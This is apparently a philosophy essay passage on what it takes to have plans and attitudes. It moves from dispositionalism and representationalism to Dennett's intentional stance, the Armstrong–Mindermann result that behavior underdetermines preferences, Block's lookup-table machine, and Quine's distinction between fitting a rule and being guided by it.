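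The profiles of different attitudes also overlap. Schwitzgebel describes a nineteen-year-old neighbor, Ethan, who owned an expensive new truck and could not afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lived that way, nearly the same tendencies would make it true that he wanted the truck more than the education, valued it more, and thought it more important. Similarly, much of what Nadia does would also fit someone who only wanted or only expected to move, and there are no sharp boundaries between the three attitudes.

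Owens, who is also a dispositionalist, doubts that each attitude has its own profile. If Nadia hated making phone calls and had an aunt with an empty apartment in Chicago, the same intention would lead to quite different behavior. In Owens's view, ascriptions of attitudes jointly describe a person's whole set of tendencies. This applies Chisholm's point about Geronimo to the entire mind.

### Systems that may have no experience

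Nadia feels nostalgia and would feel dismay. A machine might do everything else she does and feel nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a dispositional account wide if it includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, and narrow if it does not. Schwitzgebel's account is wide, while Stalnaker's and Marcus's are narrow and rest on behavior. A narrow account can mention tendencies to enter other mental states, but Stalnaker identifies even those states by how they help explain behavior.

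On a narrow account, whether a machine has attitudes does not depend on whether it feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a simple program trained by trial and error could have beliefs on Stalnaker's or Marcus's definition if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Stalnaker's pair of definitions does not seem to exclude even a thermostat.

They also discuss Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, whose characters run on a language model. One character's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in the arrangements. This behavior is enough for a narrow dispositionalist to say that the character wanted a party to take place and, if a narrow account of planning is possible,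 probably also that the character planned one.

Wide accounts give a different result. On Schwitzgebel's view, a system without experience could be at most an in-between case of a believer, however well it matched the rest of the profile. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system that could not feel pleasure would want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think wide accounts are too demanding. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. They add that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel has never argued that an account that includes experience explains more than a narrow account that already includes tendencies to think.

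How far an unfeeling system falls short also depends on the attitude. Experience seems less central to intending to move than to dreading the move. Schwitzgebel allows people to disregard parts of a profile by tacit agreement. We say a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, even though the dog can't say so. People could likewise disregard experience when they talk about machines, but they would be deciding how to use words like "intend", and they would learn nothing new about the machines. Erratic behavior is a separate obstacle, because a language model whose choices change with the wording of a request might be an in-between case even on a narrow account.

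### Findings that call for an explanation

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that representationalism explains a range of psychological findings that dispositionalism only redescribes. On their theory, to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a stored representation with a sentence-like structure. They leave it to psychologists to discover what that relation is.

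Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a card-sorting study that Bruner and colleagues published in 1956. Some people had to pull the spades and clubs out of a deck, while others had to pull out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same twenty-six cards, but people given the second instruction were slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the form of the belief about the task. Someone who believes that she is to collect spades and clubs can match a spade to her belief immediately. Someone whose belief contains two negations first has to work out that a spade is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but this restates the result without explaining it.

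In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment on how beliefs change, participants spent a long time turning knobs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the people waiting outside that the task had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task higher than those who got $20, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards make people like what they are doing. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but $1 wasn't. On this account, someone who lied for $1 had evidence that she was a bad person, which clashed with her belief that she was a good one. She relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun, so that she had not lied.

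Reverberi and colleagues reported a third finding, about inference, in 2012. People read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then a 3 flashed up too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. A simple association between the two numbers might have worked in both directions, whereas "if P then Q" lets people infer Q from P but not P from Q. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies rules of logic to representations because of their form.

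The knob-turning study is evidence that beliefs conflict and change one another, which they might do without being anything like sentences. The other two experiments bear more directly on whether beliefs have a sentence-like structure. None of the three tested intentions.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also explain the in-between cases. They hold that people keep beliefs in separate stores, and that beliefs in different stores can contradict each other. Geraldine has stored both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, and her situation determines which belief she retrieves. On their account, she is so hard on her friend because talk of teenagers and drugs activates both beliefs at once, and condemning someone else relieves the discomfort. Schwitzgebel included her harshness in his description because it seemed true to life, but his theory does not predict it. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are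 right, Tom may have two plans in two stores, and there is a further fact about him to find.

### Schwitzgebel's replies

Schwitzgebel answers the charge that dispositions explain nothing by pointing again to personality traits. "He's hot-tempered" is an ordinary explanation of why a man reacted so strongly when Jill called him a dweeb, and we learn from it that the outburst was typical of him. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that traits help us understand and predict people, but deny that a trait is part of the mechanism that produces behavior.

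Another reply is to accept the mechanism. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, allows that people may have the profiles they do because they store and use representations. A dispositionalist can then accept all the experiments. The remaining disagreement is over cases in which either the profile or the mechanism is present without the other. Schwitzgebel imagines visitors from the star Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleased with the bargain, and make plans to get more. Although we know nothing about what is inside them, he thinks it would be perverse to withhold judgment about whether they value molybdenum until someone had examined their brains. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that everyday ascriptions may well be superficial, but that this does not make belief superficial. In their view, if representations explain what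 beliefs do, then beliefs are representations.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, responds with a dilemma for representationalists. If they count any system with the right profile as storing the right representation somewhere, the two theories differ only in vocabulary. If they instead make specific claims about how the mind stores information, their theory is more likely to be false and less relevant to what we care about when we ascribe beliefs.

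In his most recent argument, from *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) tries to show how risky the specific claims are. He imagines Cynthia, who has four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and so on. With nine features to vary (such as place, price and brand) and ten values for each, she has a billion closely related beliefs. If she stored even 1 percent of them separately, she would have ten million representations about a few bottles of beer.

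Representationalists therefore say that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the rest. But "quickly derivable" covers too much. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, yet hardly anyone believes this before doing the sum. It is also unclear how to identify the core beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum proposed measuring reaction times, since retrieving a stored belief should generally take less time than inferring a new one. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate that difference from the time it takes to process the words. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) adds the related problem of determining which of all these representations caused Cynthia to get up and fetch a beer.

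The argument is strongest against the claim that people store ordinary beliefs one by one as sentences. It does not explain why the card sorters with the negative instruction were slower, and a dispositionalist who wants to explain that still has to look inside the sorters. It also does not apply to a machine like Rosie, the repair robot, whose designers decided what its store of plans contains. Schwitzgebel said in 2016 that if scientists ever found the structure that a person has whenever she believes that her daughter is at school, he would abandon dispositionalism that day.

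### Plans and tendencies as different profiles

If dispositionalism is true, the man who has decided to leave at noon still differs from the thermostat and from the woman who turns left at the bakery, because his tendencies to do with leaving make up a much richer profile. That is a fact about him, and it supports predictions, because people who have some of the tendencies in a profile usually have most of the others.

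But the difference comes in degrees. Suppose we improved the thermostat one step at a time. First it learns to start the boiler earlier on cold mornings. Then it checks the family's calendar and leaves the heating off when everyone is away. Later it postpones a software update because it would interrupt the heating at six. Each change brings the thermostat closer to the profile of something that plans to have the house warm by seven, but no single change turns a tendency into a plan.

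Once we settle what the profile includes, how closely the thermostat matches it at each stage does not depend on anyone's interests, but where we start using the word "plan" does. Schwitzgebel thinks the choice of a theory also depends on our interests. He wrote in 2002 that asking which account of belief is really true makes no more sense than asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game. A dispositionalist will also say that the man has the same plan whether his tendencies have one cause or twenty.

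## Dennett's intentional stance and the limits of behavioral evidence

Dispositionalists explain a person's attitudes in terms of what that person tends to do, think and feel. Daniel Dennett appeals to much the same tendencies, but he starts with the people who ascribe the attitudes. We talk about one another's beliefs, desires and plans because it helps us predict what people will do, and Dennett asks what the world must be like for those predictions to succeed. His answer is a form of interpretivism, the view that to have an attitude is to be best interpreted as having it, given one's behavior and circumstances.

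### Three ways to predict one machine

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer can predict its next move.

She could predict the computer's move from the laws of physics and the present state of every circuit, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. This would work in principle but take far too much calculation, so people mostly take the physical stance toward a computer when it has broken down. For example, someone who knows no chess can predict that a flooded computer won't reply with a move.

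She could take the design stance and predict the program's moves by following its instructions, assuming that every part does its job, whatever it is made of. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as routines that generate strategies, and the prediction works at any of these levels until something malfunctions. But even in 1971, the best chess programs had become too complicated for their own designers to predict this way.

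Or she could take the intentional stance and ask what the best move would be, given the rules, the goals of chess and the information the machine has. She then assumes that the machine works as designed and also that the design is good. If the machine can take her queen for free, she expects it to. She can refine the prediction by asking whether it has information about her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. If it blunders, she lowers her estimate of its rationality, as she would with a person.

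She can use all three stances on the same machine without contradicting herself. She might take the intentional stance when she plays against it, the design stance when she reprograms it and the physical stance when she repairs it. Dennett considered the choice of stance pragmatic, and in 1971 he left open whether such a machine really has beliefs. He later made the bolder claim that "all there is to being a true believer" is having behavior that the intentional strategy reliably predicts, which the computer scientist John McCarthy copied out in notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1990).

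The intentional stance is useful when there is reason to assume good design and the other two stances are impractical. Nobody needs it for a thermostat, because anyone can understand how one works. That would distinguish the thermostat from the man who has decided to leave at noon, but the distinction seems to depend on the predictor's abilities. If a creature could do all the physics in its head, it is unclear whether the man would still have plans as far as that creature was concerned.

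### The queen that comes out early

Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticize a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the story and works out several ways the remark could be true.

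The program might consider its pieces in order from least to most valuable, moving a more valuable piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lesser one. This should keep it from moving the queen early. But the routine that scores moves might favor aggressive ones, because its author was thinking of the middle game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so pawn and knight moves would keep scoring too low, and the program would soon reach the queen.

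Alternatively, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the center. Good opponents exploit them, and before long the program can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Cummins thinks it is misleading to say that this program thinks anything about early queen moves. If either player has the goal of drawing out the queen, it is the opponent.

In Cummins's view, even a program that contained the instruction "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen" would not believe that it should bring out its queen early. It would execute the instruction as a rubber band stretches when pulled, so it would have only a behavioral disposition. A belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to correction by evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes much closer to this.

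Experiments at the chessboard would help show whether a program could also *plan* to get its queen out early, although nothing in it represents the plan. If the queen's usual way out were blocked, a player with a plan would look for another route and would avoid putting a bishop on the one square the queen needed. The program with the poor tactics would do neither, and against a weak opponent who never threatened its knights, it would leave its queen on its starting square. So the designer's remark predicted the program's play well in ordinary games but would have failed in unusual ones.

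This doesn't show that every plan needs its own stored sentence. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wing respects although nothing in the bird represents them. Suppose a program did clear a path for its queen, kept the right squares free, and stopped doing both once the queen was out. An interpretivist would credit it with a plan, wherever in the program those tendencies came from. Cummins would want to know whether any state of the machine served as a premise for all these decisions. (Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a vast table is the extreme case of a system with the right pattern and no such state.)

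### When a pattern is really there

Dennett explains what he means by a real pattern with six pictures, which he calls frames. One program made them all by printing ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars. It also reversed some of the dots at random. The noise was 1 percent in frame D, 10 percent in B, 25 percent in A and C, 33 percent in E, and 50 percent in F. The bars are almost perfect in D and invisible in F.

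One can send a frame by listing every dot in order, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Dennett borrows from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness and proposes that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

By a standard formula from information theory, if a fraction p of the dots are exceptions, an efficient code needs about 900 × H(p) bits to identify them, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is about 73 bits for D, 422 for B, 730 for A and C, and 823 for E. By Dennett's test, then, the bars are real even in E, provided that the rule itself takes fewer than 77 bits. In F, the exceptions alone take all 900 bits, and adding the rule only makes the message longer, so there are no bars by this test, even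 though the program that printed F began with bars. Likewise, an intention that made no difference to anything a person did or would do would not count as real.

A larger example answers the worry about the creature that can do physics in its head. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell is off. The whole grid is visible, and the rule involves no chance. In principle, the cells could be arranged to form a working computer that plays chess against itself. This would take about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometers wide if each cell were a millimeter across. Someone who applied the rule to every cell could predict the screen perfectly. Someone who recognized the chess player could predict much of what would happen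 by working out White's best move, although she would go wrong if the program played badly or if stray debris broke the machine. The chess pattern exists even though the first observer doesn't need it to make predictions.

### Two interpreters, different mistakes

Some data contain more than one real pattern. Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the dots in frame E. Jones bets on plain bars and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule is wrong only 5 percent of the time. With one-dollar bets at even odds, Jones gains about 34 cents per bet on average, and Brown gains 90. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one, Jones makes about $1.02 while Brown makes 90 cents. Brown may say that his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that he would be losing money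 if his own pattern were an illusion.

Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but they idealize her in different ways, so they sometimes make different predictions. Each expects some errors. When Brown wrongly predicts that Ella will order the steak instead of the lobster, he attributes the error to noise. They can also disagree about something momentous, such as whether Ella will decide to kill herself. Even if Brown correctly predicts that she will, Dennett denies that this must show Brown's interpretation is better, because Jones may have had just as many successes elsewhere. There may be no pattern in their errors that either could use to improve.

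This doesn't protect every interpretation. Suppose someone maintains that Ella didn't know the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and that she made this mistake because of some fantasy she once had. If each excuse needs another, the explanation soon becomes more complicated than the behavior it is meant to explain.

A critic will say that Ella must have made up her mind at some point, and that a close enough look at her last moments would have favored Brown. Dennett agrees that it would have, but says that looking so closely means dropping from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance, whose details both men had agreed to ignore. This reply is less convincing for plans than for Ella's general outlook. If forming a plan puts a person into a single state that controls many tendencies, as planning theory suggests, those details are evidence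 about exactly what Brown and Jones disagree on.

Dennett's conclusion depends on there being no such state, as he acknowledges. The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are sentences in the brain, which would make the untidiness of behavior like noise added to a clean original. If Fodor is right, one interpretation of Ella can match the original better than the other. Dennett thinks another kind of process could produce the same tidy appearance. To illustrate this, he made a second set of frames without printing sharp bars. He scattered black dots most densely around five positions, then repeatedly placed a small window on the frame at random and gave all the dots inside it the majority color. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerged. A careful observer could tell the two kinds of frame apart, because the second process sometimes puts an edge one dot away from where it should be. But someone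 who only wanted to predict the dots could reasonably ignore the difference.

Which kind of process underlies human plans is an empirical question. For Rosie, the repair robot, the designers have already settled it, and Brown and Jones could resolve any disagreement by looking in its store of plans.

Donald Davidson also thought that we find beliefs and desires by interpreting behavior, and he relied on the principle of charity. Interpreters who start with no knowledge of a speaker's language have to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and coherent by the interpreters' own standards. Otherwise they could pair any odd meaning with an equally odd belief, and nothing the speaker said would be evidence against their interpretation. Dennett similarly assumes rationality, because he thinks ascribing beliefs yields no predictions unless we also suppose that the believer draws the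 obvious conclusions. But he supports this assumption by pointing to a system's origins, since natural selection and competent engineers both tend to produce designs that suit a purpose. He also allows that the assumption can turn out to be a bad one for a particular system, whereas Davidson thought that a creature nobody could interpret charitably would not have beliefs.

Davidson found it unremarkable that two interpretations might fit one person equally well. He compared them to temperature scales: the same air is at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed, because a simple formula converts Fahrenheit into Celsius and leaves no disagreement. Two interpretations can still make irreconcilable predictions, such as that Ella will kill herself and that she won't.

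### Why attitudes are not fictions, and whether Dennett is a behaviorist

Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which engineers use all the time even though they are not pieces of matter. He also defines his "lost sock center" as the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined and as abstract as a center of gravity, but it has no use. The real abstractions, in the sense that interests him, are those that help us describe and predict the world. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns.

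Dennett holds that attitudes have causal powers. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The beliefs the sign produces predict the size of the crowd better than the color of its letters does, and experimenters could confirm this by varying one factor at a time.

Some readers take all this for behaviorism, and Dennett gave them some reason to. *An Assessment of a Part of Dennett's Intentional Systems Theory* quotes him describing his approach in 1981 as a "holistic logical behaviorism". The logical behaviorists of the early twentieth century had hoped to translate each statement about the mind into statements about behavior. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that project failed because of the problem Chisholm raised using the example of Geronimo. By calling his approach "holistic", Dennett accepts Chisholm's point, since he interprets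 the whole person at once instead of trying to translate beliefs one at a time.

He is even further from B. F. Skinner's radical behaviorism. Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, defines that position by its attempt to explain behavior without propositional attitudes, and the intentional stance consists in using them. Dennett also thinks that what happens inside the head matters and can be studied. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) puts his own "behaviorism" in quotation marks and argues with Patricia Churchland and V. S. Ramachandran about why people don't notice a hole in what they see at the eye's blind spot. The brain might paint in the missing region or just conclude that there is more of the same. People could report the same experience in either case, but Dennett treats the choice as an empirical question and suggests looking for effects that could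 occur only if the brain had represented the region point by point. So he accepts that there are facts about internal processing beyond what people say and do. He denies only that the brain must contain a separate item for every attitude we ascribe.

### What "a matter of interpretation" can mean

People who say that having a plan is a matter of interpretation, not fact, could mean at least three things. They could mean that it depends on an interpreter, so that the man at his desk would have a different plan if someone else interpreted him, and none if nobody did. They could mean that it is indeterminate, because two interpretations fit everything about him equally well and nothing makes either one correct. Or they could mean that norms of rationality govern the ascription, because we can credit him with a plan only if we suppose that his beliefs, desires and actions fit together more or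 less as they should.

None of these claims implies either of the others, as three examples show. In a tennis match without appeals, whether a serve counts as out depends on the umpire. But once the umpire has called it, there is only one answer, and the call doesn't require assuming that the ball is rational. A checkered cloth can be described as black squares on white or as white squares on black, and nothing settles which color is the background. That would be true even if no one ever looked at the cloth, and it has nothing to do with rationality. To call a page of symbols a proof is to say that it meets the norms of logic, but the page either meets them or doesn't, even if no one is left to read it.

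The case of the proof shows that ascriptions of plans may rest on assumptions about rationality and still be true or false regardless of who is asking.

Davidson and Dennett both accept that norms of rationality govern interpretation. They also both accept some indeterminacy, though Davidson thinks it harmless. This indeterminacy differs from Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, in which a person only partly fits the profile of an attitude. Dennett's position on interpreters is less clear. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it, which makes it sound like the tennis serve. By 1991 he held that patterns exist whether or not anyone finds them, and that observers only choose which real patterns to use.

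### Opposite preferences, identical behavior

Ella's interpreters made different predictions, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that interpretations can disagree completely about what someone wants and still agree about everything the person does. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine is meant to infer what people want from their behavior.

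In their model, a person follows a policy π, in the machine-learning sense. A reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. (It is not a plan in Bratman's sense.) A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behavior if p(R) = π.

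Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

The man who leaves at noon is a less trivial example. There are two situations, before noon and noon, and two actions, staying and leaving. Under reward function R, he wants to stay at his desk before noon and leave at noon, and under −R he wants the opposite.

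| Situation | What he does | R for staying / leaving | Action with the highest R | −R for staying / leaving | Action with the lowest −R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before noon | Stays | 1 / 0 | Stay | −1 / 0 | Stay |
| Noon | Leaves | 0 / 1 | Leave | 0 / −1 | Leave |

A planner that picks the action with the highest reward under R explains everything he does, and a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward under −R explains it equally well. On the second interpretation, he wants to be out of the office all morning and at his desk at noon, but he always does what he wants least. He might also want nothing and have a planner that makes him stay and then leave.

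Watching him for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows his whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. Their result applies to plans as well as wants, at least as far as behavior goes, since a man who plans to leave at noon and succeeds could act just like a man who plans to stay and always fails to carry out the plan.

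Simplicity, which scientists often use to break ties between hypotheses, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A few more lines of code can turn any compatible pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines can also turn the policy into an absurd pair, such as one describing a man who wants nothing and acts out the policy anyway, or a man who wants exactly what he does at every moment and always gets it. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

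A planner and reward function that reverse all of a person's desires do nearly as well as the correct pair, (p, R). The reversed pair is (−p, −R), where the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). It produces the same policy, since −p(−R) = p(R), and describing it takes only two extra minus signs.

The correct pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how the person falls short of rationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A correct account of those people would have to say how strong the effect was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part of the argument rather than prove it. The rest of the argument also depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language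 in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair, but they would first have to know which pair is correct.

Other measures of simplicity do not rule out the absurd pairs either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove them. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favors the pair in which the man wants nothing. If the planner and the reward function had to be about equally complex, one could still meet that requirement by using one absurd pair for some situations and another for the rest.

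The theorem shows that behavior alone does not determine preferences, but there could still be a fact about what the man wants. A representationalist can say that this fact is inside him and that his policy is incomplete evidence of it. Davidson and Dennett can say that the reversed pair was never a serious interpretation. Their reason would be that interpreting someone means assuming he mostly does what makes sense given what he wants, but that assumption doesn't come from the man's behavior.

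### Assumptions that restore an answer

In practice, people often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that weren't learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behavior and which desires are likely.

One option is to assume that people are fully rational, as economists do when they infer preferences from choices. This assumption selects R over −R in the table, but it also implies that people want the results of all their mistakes. If a woman lost a chess game she could have won, we would have to conclude that she wanted to lose.

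Many researchers assume instead that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Better actions are then more likely, but occasional mistakes are unsurprising. This works well when mistakes are random, but many are not. A man who means to go to bed at eleven every night and is still up at one will seem to prefer staying up, and observing him for more nights will only strengthen that impression. Owain Evans and colleagues handled some such cases by building particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the model and inferring them together with the preferences. Their method requires someone to decide beforehand which departures from rationality to look for.

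Formal measures of goal-directedness rely on similar assumptions. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's stances into two families of hypotheses. A "device" hypothesis describes a system directly by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an "agent" hypothesis describes it by a goal that it pursues. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, based on its behavior and on each hypothesis's prior probability, which has to come from something other than that behavior.

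In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed another measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it noisily pursues some goal than by guessing at random. The score depends on which goals one considers. If they include the goal of doing exactly what the system does in each situation, even a thermostat scores as high as possible. The measure can therefore separate thermostats from people only if researchers exclude such goals.

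Another possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table include another king and two tens, so only the other two tens could beat her. Bob has been playing as if he had them. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. Either desire would lead her to call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

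If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell which it is from her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But reading the code helps only if the quantity the programmer labeled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Alice's brain has no such labels, so anyone who looked there for her motives would first have to work out what its states represent.

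## Same behavior, different internal organization

Alice could have called Bob's bet for either of two opposite motives, so the call alone doesn't reveal which one she had, but her code could. Some philosophers would object that if two systems would behave the same way in every situation, they must have the same wants and plans, however their code differs. If they are right, looking inside a machine is only a shortcut to predicting its behavior. The best-known argument against this view is about intelligence, but it also applies to plans.

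### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued in 1981 that intelligence is not just a matter of what a system can do. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. A system without it presumably has no plans either. His argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence were only a matter of behavior, anything that could reply sensibly to whatever people typed would be intelligent.
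2. A machine could do this by looking up every reply in a list.
3. That machine would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behavior.

Block states the opening premise in the form most favorable to behaviorists. He speaks of a capacity to reply sensibly rather than a disposition, because a paralyzed person or someone pretending to be stupid may have no tendency to reply and still be intelligent. He also lets behaviorists assume that they can define "sensible" without mentioning minds.

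To show that the machine is possible, Block considers all the conversations that people could type in an hour. Their number is finite because English has finitely many words. A large team could in principle go through them all and record those in which one party always makes sense, perhaps by replying as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a recorded conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

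Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Suppose someone asks the machine about lunchtime and it says it is leaving at noon. It would then turn down a meeting at 12:15, and if told that its train was running early, it would say it had better leave sooner. The man at his desk would answer the same way. But the machine types these sentences only because they come next in a recorded conversation, and it hasn't decided when to leave.

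The argument also covers behavior other than typing. A robot whose senses have limited resolution, as a digital camera does, can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle list a movement for each sequence.

In his 1983 book *Sense and Content*, Christopher Peacocke described a human body controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals about what a typical human would do, given a particular history and current stimulation. The body therefore acts as a human being would in any circumstances, but Peacocke denied that it has beliefs or intentions. This verdict depends on the computer containing nothing but conditionals, not on its distance from the body. If the radio linked the same body to a living brain on Mars, most people would say that someone was thinking a long way from her own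 limbs.

Block allows that intelligent beings may think differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but turn out to have a very different psychology, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that looking up replies is too simple a process to count as thinking.

### Is the table a fair example?

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, the list would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett suggested amending that claim to say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without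 a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that accepting this means accepting his conclusion, because the amendment puts a condition on the internal process.

A real machine that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject cannot be working from a table like this one, because the table would be too large. Its behavior is therefore good evidence that it uses a more economical process, but much weaker evidence about what that process is.

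Another reply is that the machine's success comes from its makers' intelligence. Block agrees, and compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability at chess. But if designers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is.

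According to this reply, sensible conversation is always a sign of intelligence somewhere, even if not in the thing that is talking. But Block adds in a footnote that the table could have come into existence by a cosmic accident, and the machine would be just as unintelligent without any makers. Such an accident is so improbable that we can ignore it when we meet a sensible talker, so the reply is sound as a claim about evidence. But it does not show that the talker itself must be intelligent.

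Critics can also question the intuition that the machine isn't intelligent. Block admits that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. He had once described a robot run by an army of people and suggested that it had no mental life. William Lycan replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it would seem just as absurd that they added up to anyone's experience. Similarly, people who imagine Block's machine may be thinking of the small program that does the searching and forgetting the list, which is larger than anything they have encountered. Block traces the intuition to the extreme simplicity of what the machine does. That is a reason to trust the intuition, but it won't persuade a critic who thinks simple operations on an enormous memory could amount to thought.

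In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) uses Block's example to criticize a study by Microsoft researchers that credited the language model GPT-4 with signs of general intelligence because of its answers to new and varied problems. He argues that similar tests work for children partly because we already know that their brains resemble adult brains, whereas we have no such knowledge about language models. He also cites Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was picking up cues from people who knew the answers.

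Investigators exposed Hans with a behavioral test in which the people asking the questions did not know the answers. Hans and a mathematician would behave differently in that test, so their dispositions differ. Block designed his machine so that no behavioral test could expose it. Most real doubts about whether a system is planning are probably more like the doubts about Hans, and a better behavioral experiment might settle them.

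### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, describes two English grammars that count exactly the same sentences as correct. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Quine says both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it truly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. A rule guides people's behavior only if it is among the causes of that behavior and they know the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides those speakers.

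In the same sense, a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. The woman who turns left at the bakery out of habit fits the rule "turn left at the bakery" and perhaps also "take the shortest way home". The man who leaves at noon fits the rule "leave at noon", but his decision also guides him.

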